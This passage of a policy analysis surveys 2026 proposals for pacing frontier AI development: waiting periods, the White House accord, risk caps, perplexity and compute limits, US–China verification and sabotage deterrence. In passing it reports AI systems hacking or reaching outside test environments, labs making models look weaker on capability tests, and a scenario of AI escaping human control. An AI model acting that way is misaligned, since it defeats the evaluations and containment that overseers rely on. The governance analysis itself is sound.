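*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on the plan. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed private testers could block a release or further training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A lab would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and it could not pass certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

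The waiting period targets the feedback loop most directly. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier, during which it can still use them for safety and security work.

Suppose a lab needs eight months to build a new model, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. The table shows how many months after the start the lab finishes each model if it keeps using the old model for research during the wait.

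| Wait before using each new model | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Half a month | 8 | 12.3 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| 2 months | 8 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 months | 8 | 13.5 | 17 | 19 |

Anthropic's wait would delay this lab's fourth model by about three weeks, and the longer waits would delay it by three or four months. Each half-month wait delays the next model by only a week, because research continues at half the speed during the wait. A fixed wait doesn't stop the loop. With a three-month wait, the lab finishes the fourth model a month before it can start using the third. Amodei's agency would have to keep lengthening the wait as research sped up.

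A waiting period reduces the reward for being first, because the leader can't immediately use its new model to pull further ahead. Evaluators could check compliance from records of which model worked on which project. Deciding what counts as safety work would be harder, since some of it also makes models more useful for research. A lab could also avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities".

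Anthropic's other voluntary steps may hurt it more. Parekh reports that the company put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more than 100 extra technical staff into safety and security. A six-week delay is long in a race this close. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

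### Supporters and critics

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the first essay within hours, according to Parekh. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington dismissed the plan as a hoax. Support from the heads of rival labs fits the stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the others join in. That support was also easy to give, since it didn't require any of them to slow down.

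Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning support for rules that would serve its own interests.

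Whether a limit protects the leading companies depends on its design. If every lab may advance by ten points a year on some measure, a lab ten points behind stays ten points behind. A ceiling lets other labs catch up, because the leader has to stop when it gets there. Testing requirements cost a small company a larger share of its budget than a big one, which is a reason to exempt companies far from the frontier. OpenAI raises a similar concern in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which says that rules should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law".

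Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI escaped human control after six more generations of Claude, 14-day waits would delay the escape by 84 days. Even this assumes that capability research stops during each wait. He wants Anthropic to stop developing more powerful models whatever its competitors do, and to use the decision to warn the public. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that even Anthropic's standards are inadequate, so a race to match them does not justify racing to build superintelligence.

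### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". They came from Nvidia, Meta and the four top American labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI systems hacked or reached outside their test environments. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company:

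1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

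The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The public may want more, since 55 percent of Americans said in a poll from that month that it would be good to slow AI development (cited in The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

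Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still decides how much compute to put into capability research and gains as much as before from speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this. The audits could lower the risk if they led labs to do more or better safety research, although in Gan's model the labs would respond by speeding up, which would cancel part of the benefit.

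Audits could also help enforce a future speed limit, because an auditor who already knows a lab's systems could check how it uses its compute or when it starts using a new model. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a lab can't use them to confirm that its rivals are being careful.

### Capping each company's risk

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 plan offers four options and recommends starting with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a lab uses only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring labs to use their compute to serve outside customers. Inspectors would then only need to look for large jobs that weren't for customers. But requiring all compute to go to customers would leave none for safety research, and an exemption would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as safety research.

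The plan also includes a more flexible system, in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe and the government caps it. Suppose a lab working at full speed has a risk of 2 percent a month, half from models already in use and half from building stronger ones. It could meet a cap of 1.5 percent by halving its pace, or by keeping its pace and doing enough safety research to cut both risks by a quarter. Safety research would then let a lab go faster, whereas in most race models it slows the lab down. Slowing down alone could not meet a cap below 1 percent, because even a complete pause in development would leave the risk from existing models.

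METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest that the hazard estimate is the weak point. If one assessor estimates a hazard of 0.5 percent and another 3 percent, whether the lab can continue depends on which assessor is used. Labs that pick their own assessors will favour lenient ones, so it would be better for the government to assign assessors.

A cap on each company's risk also lets the total risk grow with the number of companies. If the risks are independent and the government wants to keep the total at 10 percent, it can allow three companies about 3.5 percent each, but only about 2.1 percent each if there are five. Existing labs would then have a reason to oppose newcomers, because each one would reduce everyone's allowance.

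### What to measure

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Such limits require a way to measure capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

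Perplexity is pretraining loss expressed on a different scale. If a model gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance every time, its perplexity is 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Testers can measure it on any text after pretraining, before the lab has spent months turning the model into a useful agent.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but differed greatly in capability. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

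A lab under a ceiling has a reason to cheat by making its model look worse than it is. It could train the model to predict the test text badly while keeping its other skills. Secret tests would make this harder. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But secret tests don't help when a model is dangerous in ways that perplexity doesn't reflect. Combining several measures would make cheating harder, but it would also give labs more to dispute.

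### Limiting research compute

Regulators could instead limit the compute that goes into capability research, as Gan's common rule does. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are easy to detect, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, inspectors can count chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

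A compute limit makes it harder for a lab to turn money into a lead, but it has to become stricter over time. Under Gan's square-root rule, a lab that cuts research from 50 to 12.5 percent of its compute halves its pace. If its total compute doubles every six months, then after a year 12.5 percent is as much compute as 50 percent was before, and the lab is back at its original pace. A limit on the number of chips would avoid this but would still weaken as software improved.

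Counting chips is also easier than finding out what they are used for. When AI systems do the research, much of the work is running models, which looks similar to serving customers. A lab could have a friendly company pose as a customer and do capability research. Inspectors would need access to records of the work as well as electricity meters and chip inventories. Larsen and Dean's proposal for audited disclosures of compute use would be a first step, because a regulator could see how labs divide their compute before deciding what to limit.

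### Antitrust law and missing powers

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a pact to delay better models could look like an agreement to restrict output. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" test to certain research ventures and standards bodies, so the authorities weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Gan thinks the model supports treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. The White House accord may raise the same problem because its signatories will meet regularly, although their commitments don't concern speed.

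If Congress set the limit, the labs would not need an agreement with one another, but Congress may be too slow. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that a government agency could not simply impose the plan, because no existing law explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability limits. The comment is not a legal opinion, and the government has used other existing powers before. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

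### Developers outside the agreement

A voluntary agreement covers only the companies that sign it. Amazon, which made the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was not among the six signatories of the White House accord. If the signatories slowed down, a company like Amazon could catch up and then face no limit. A law that applied to any company near the frontier would cover it once it caught up, but a company might avoid the law by splitting its work between several smaller firms or moving it abroad.

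Foreign labs are harder to include. A limit on American labs alone uses up the American lead, and in Gan's model this greatly reduces how long they can delay. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls and backs three bills in Congress for this purpose, which Mowshowitz also supports. But tighter controls may make it harder to persuade China to sign an agreement, since they give it more reason to think the United States wants to win the race rather than slow it.

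### Checking an agreement with China

The United States and China would each want proof that the other was keeping to a limit. As a modest start, the White House has taken steps, which Amodei welcomed, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would depend on each side telling the truth.

Each country could declare its large data centres, let inspectors count the chips, and accept checks on what the chips are used for. Satellites can help to find undeclared sites, but they are less useful for measuring them. For example, the upper end of Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger was almost four times the lower end. Satellites also can't distinguish a chip that answers customers' questions from one that trains a new model. Inspectors inside the data centres could, but each government would worry that they were stealing secrets.

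*Article III*, part of a draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency with separate divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research. Research controls matter more the longer the agreement lasts, because better software reduces the number of chips needed to train a given model. Suppose a dangerous model now needs 100,000 chips to train. If software efficiency kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the same model would need 40,000 chips after one year, 6,400 after three and about ten after ten years. Inspectors can find a site with 100,000 chips but not one with ten. A long agreement would therefore have to slow software research too, and researchers can do some of that work on ordinary computers.

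The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but does not predict it. A shorter agreement would be easier to verify but would leave less time for safety research.

Verification also has to be fast. In Gan's illustrative path, the second half of the capability range takes about three months, so inspectors who visit every six months might discover a violation only after the violator had finished.

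### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that don't trust inspections might threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of this deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one country tried to gain a decisive lead, rivals would disable its project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. No country would then expect to gain much from racing.

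As a hypothetical example, suppose a government values a successful secret project at 100 and expects to lose 50 if a rival discovers and destroys it. The project is worth trying only if the chance of that happening is below two thirds. Better intelligence gathering by rivals therefore makes racing less attractive, even without a treaty.

The threat works only if the rival can see the project in time, can stop it, and would accept the risk of war. A country could hide its most advanced models or spread its computing over many sites. If it copied the model weights, destroying one data centre might achieve little. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about a Chinese attack also matter here, because a government that expects no attack has no reason to slow down.

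Sabotage could also go wrong when nobody is trying to seize power. An ordinary training run might look like a bid for dominance, and an accident at a data centre might look like an attack. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which activities they would consider threatening. But if they could also verify that neither was doing those things, they would have most of what a treaty requires.

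### What the law already requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, so only California's is in force as of December 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the three laws, and MINT Lab describes the Illinois audits in detail.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
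| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar rules, plus yearly independent audits with published summaries |

None of these measures limits speed, research compute or capability. They can embarrass a lab that breaks its own safety rules, but the lab can still write rules that allow it to race. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company covered, since they all earn more than $500 million a year.

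The Illinois audits may be the most useful part, because *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and 47 co-authors (2026), finds that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. But the audits test whether a company complies with its obligations, and a company can comply fully while developing AI as fast as it likes.

Laws written mainly for released products can also miss dangers inside a lab. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to European regulators, and cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to incidents during internal testing. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes regular, confidential reports to the federal government on how far labs have automated their research. The government would need similar information to enforce a waiting period, though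 the reports themselves would not slow labs down.

At the federal level, NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* describes a voluntary system created in June 2026 that lets developers share their most powerful models with the government up to 30 days before release. Even a mandatory delay of this kind would do little to slow automated research, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.
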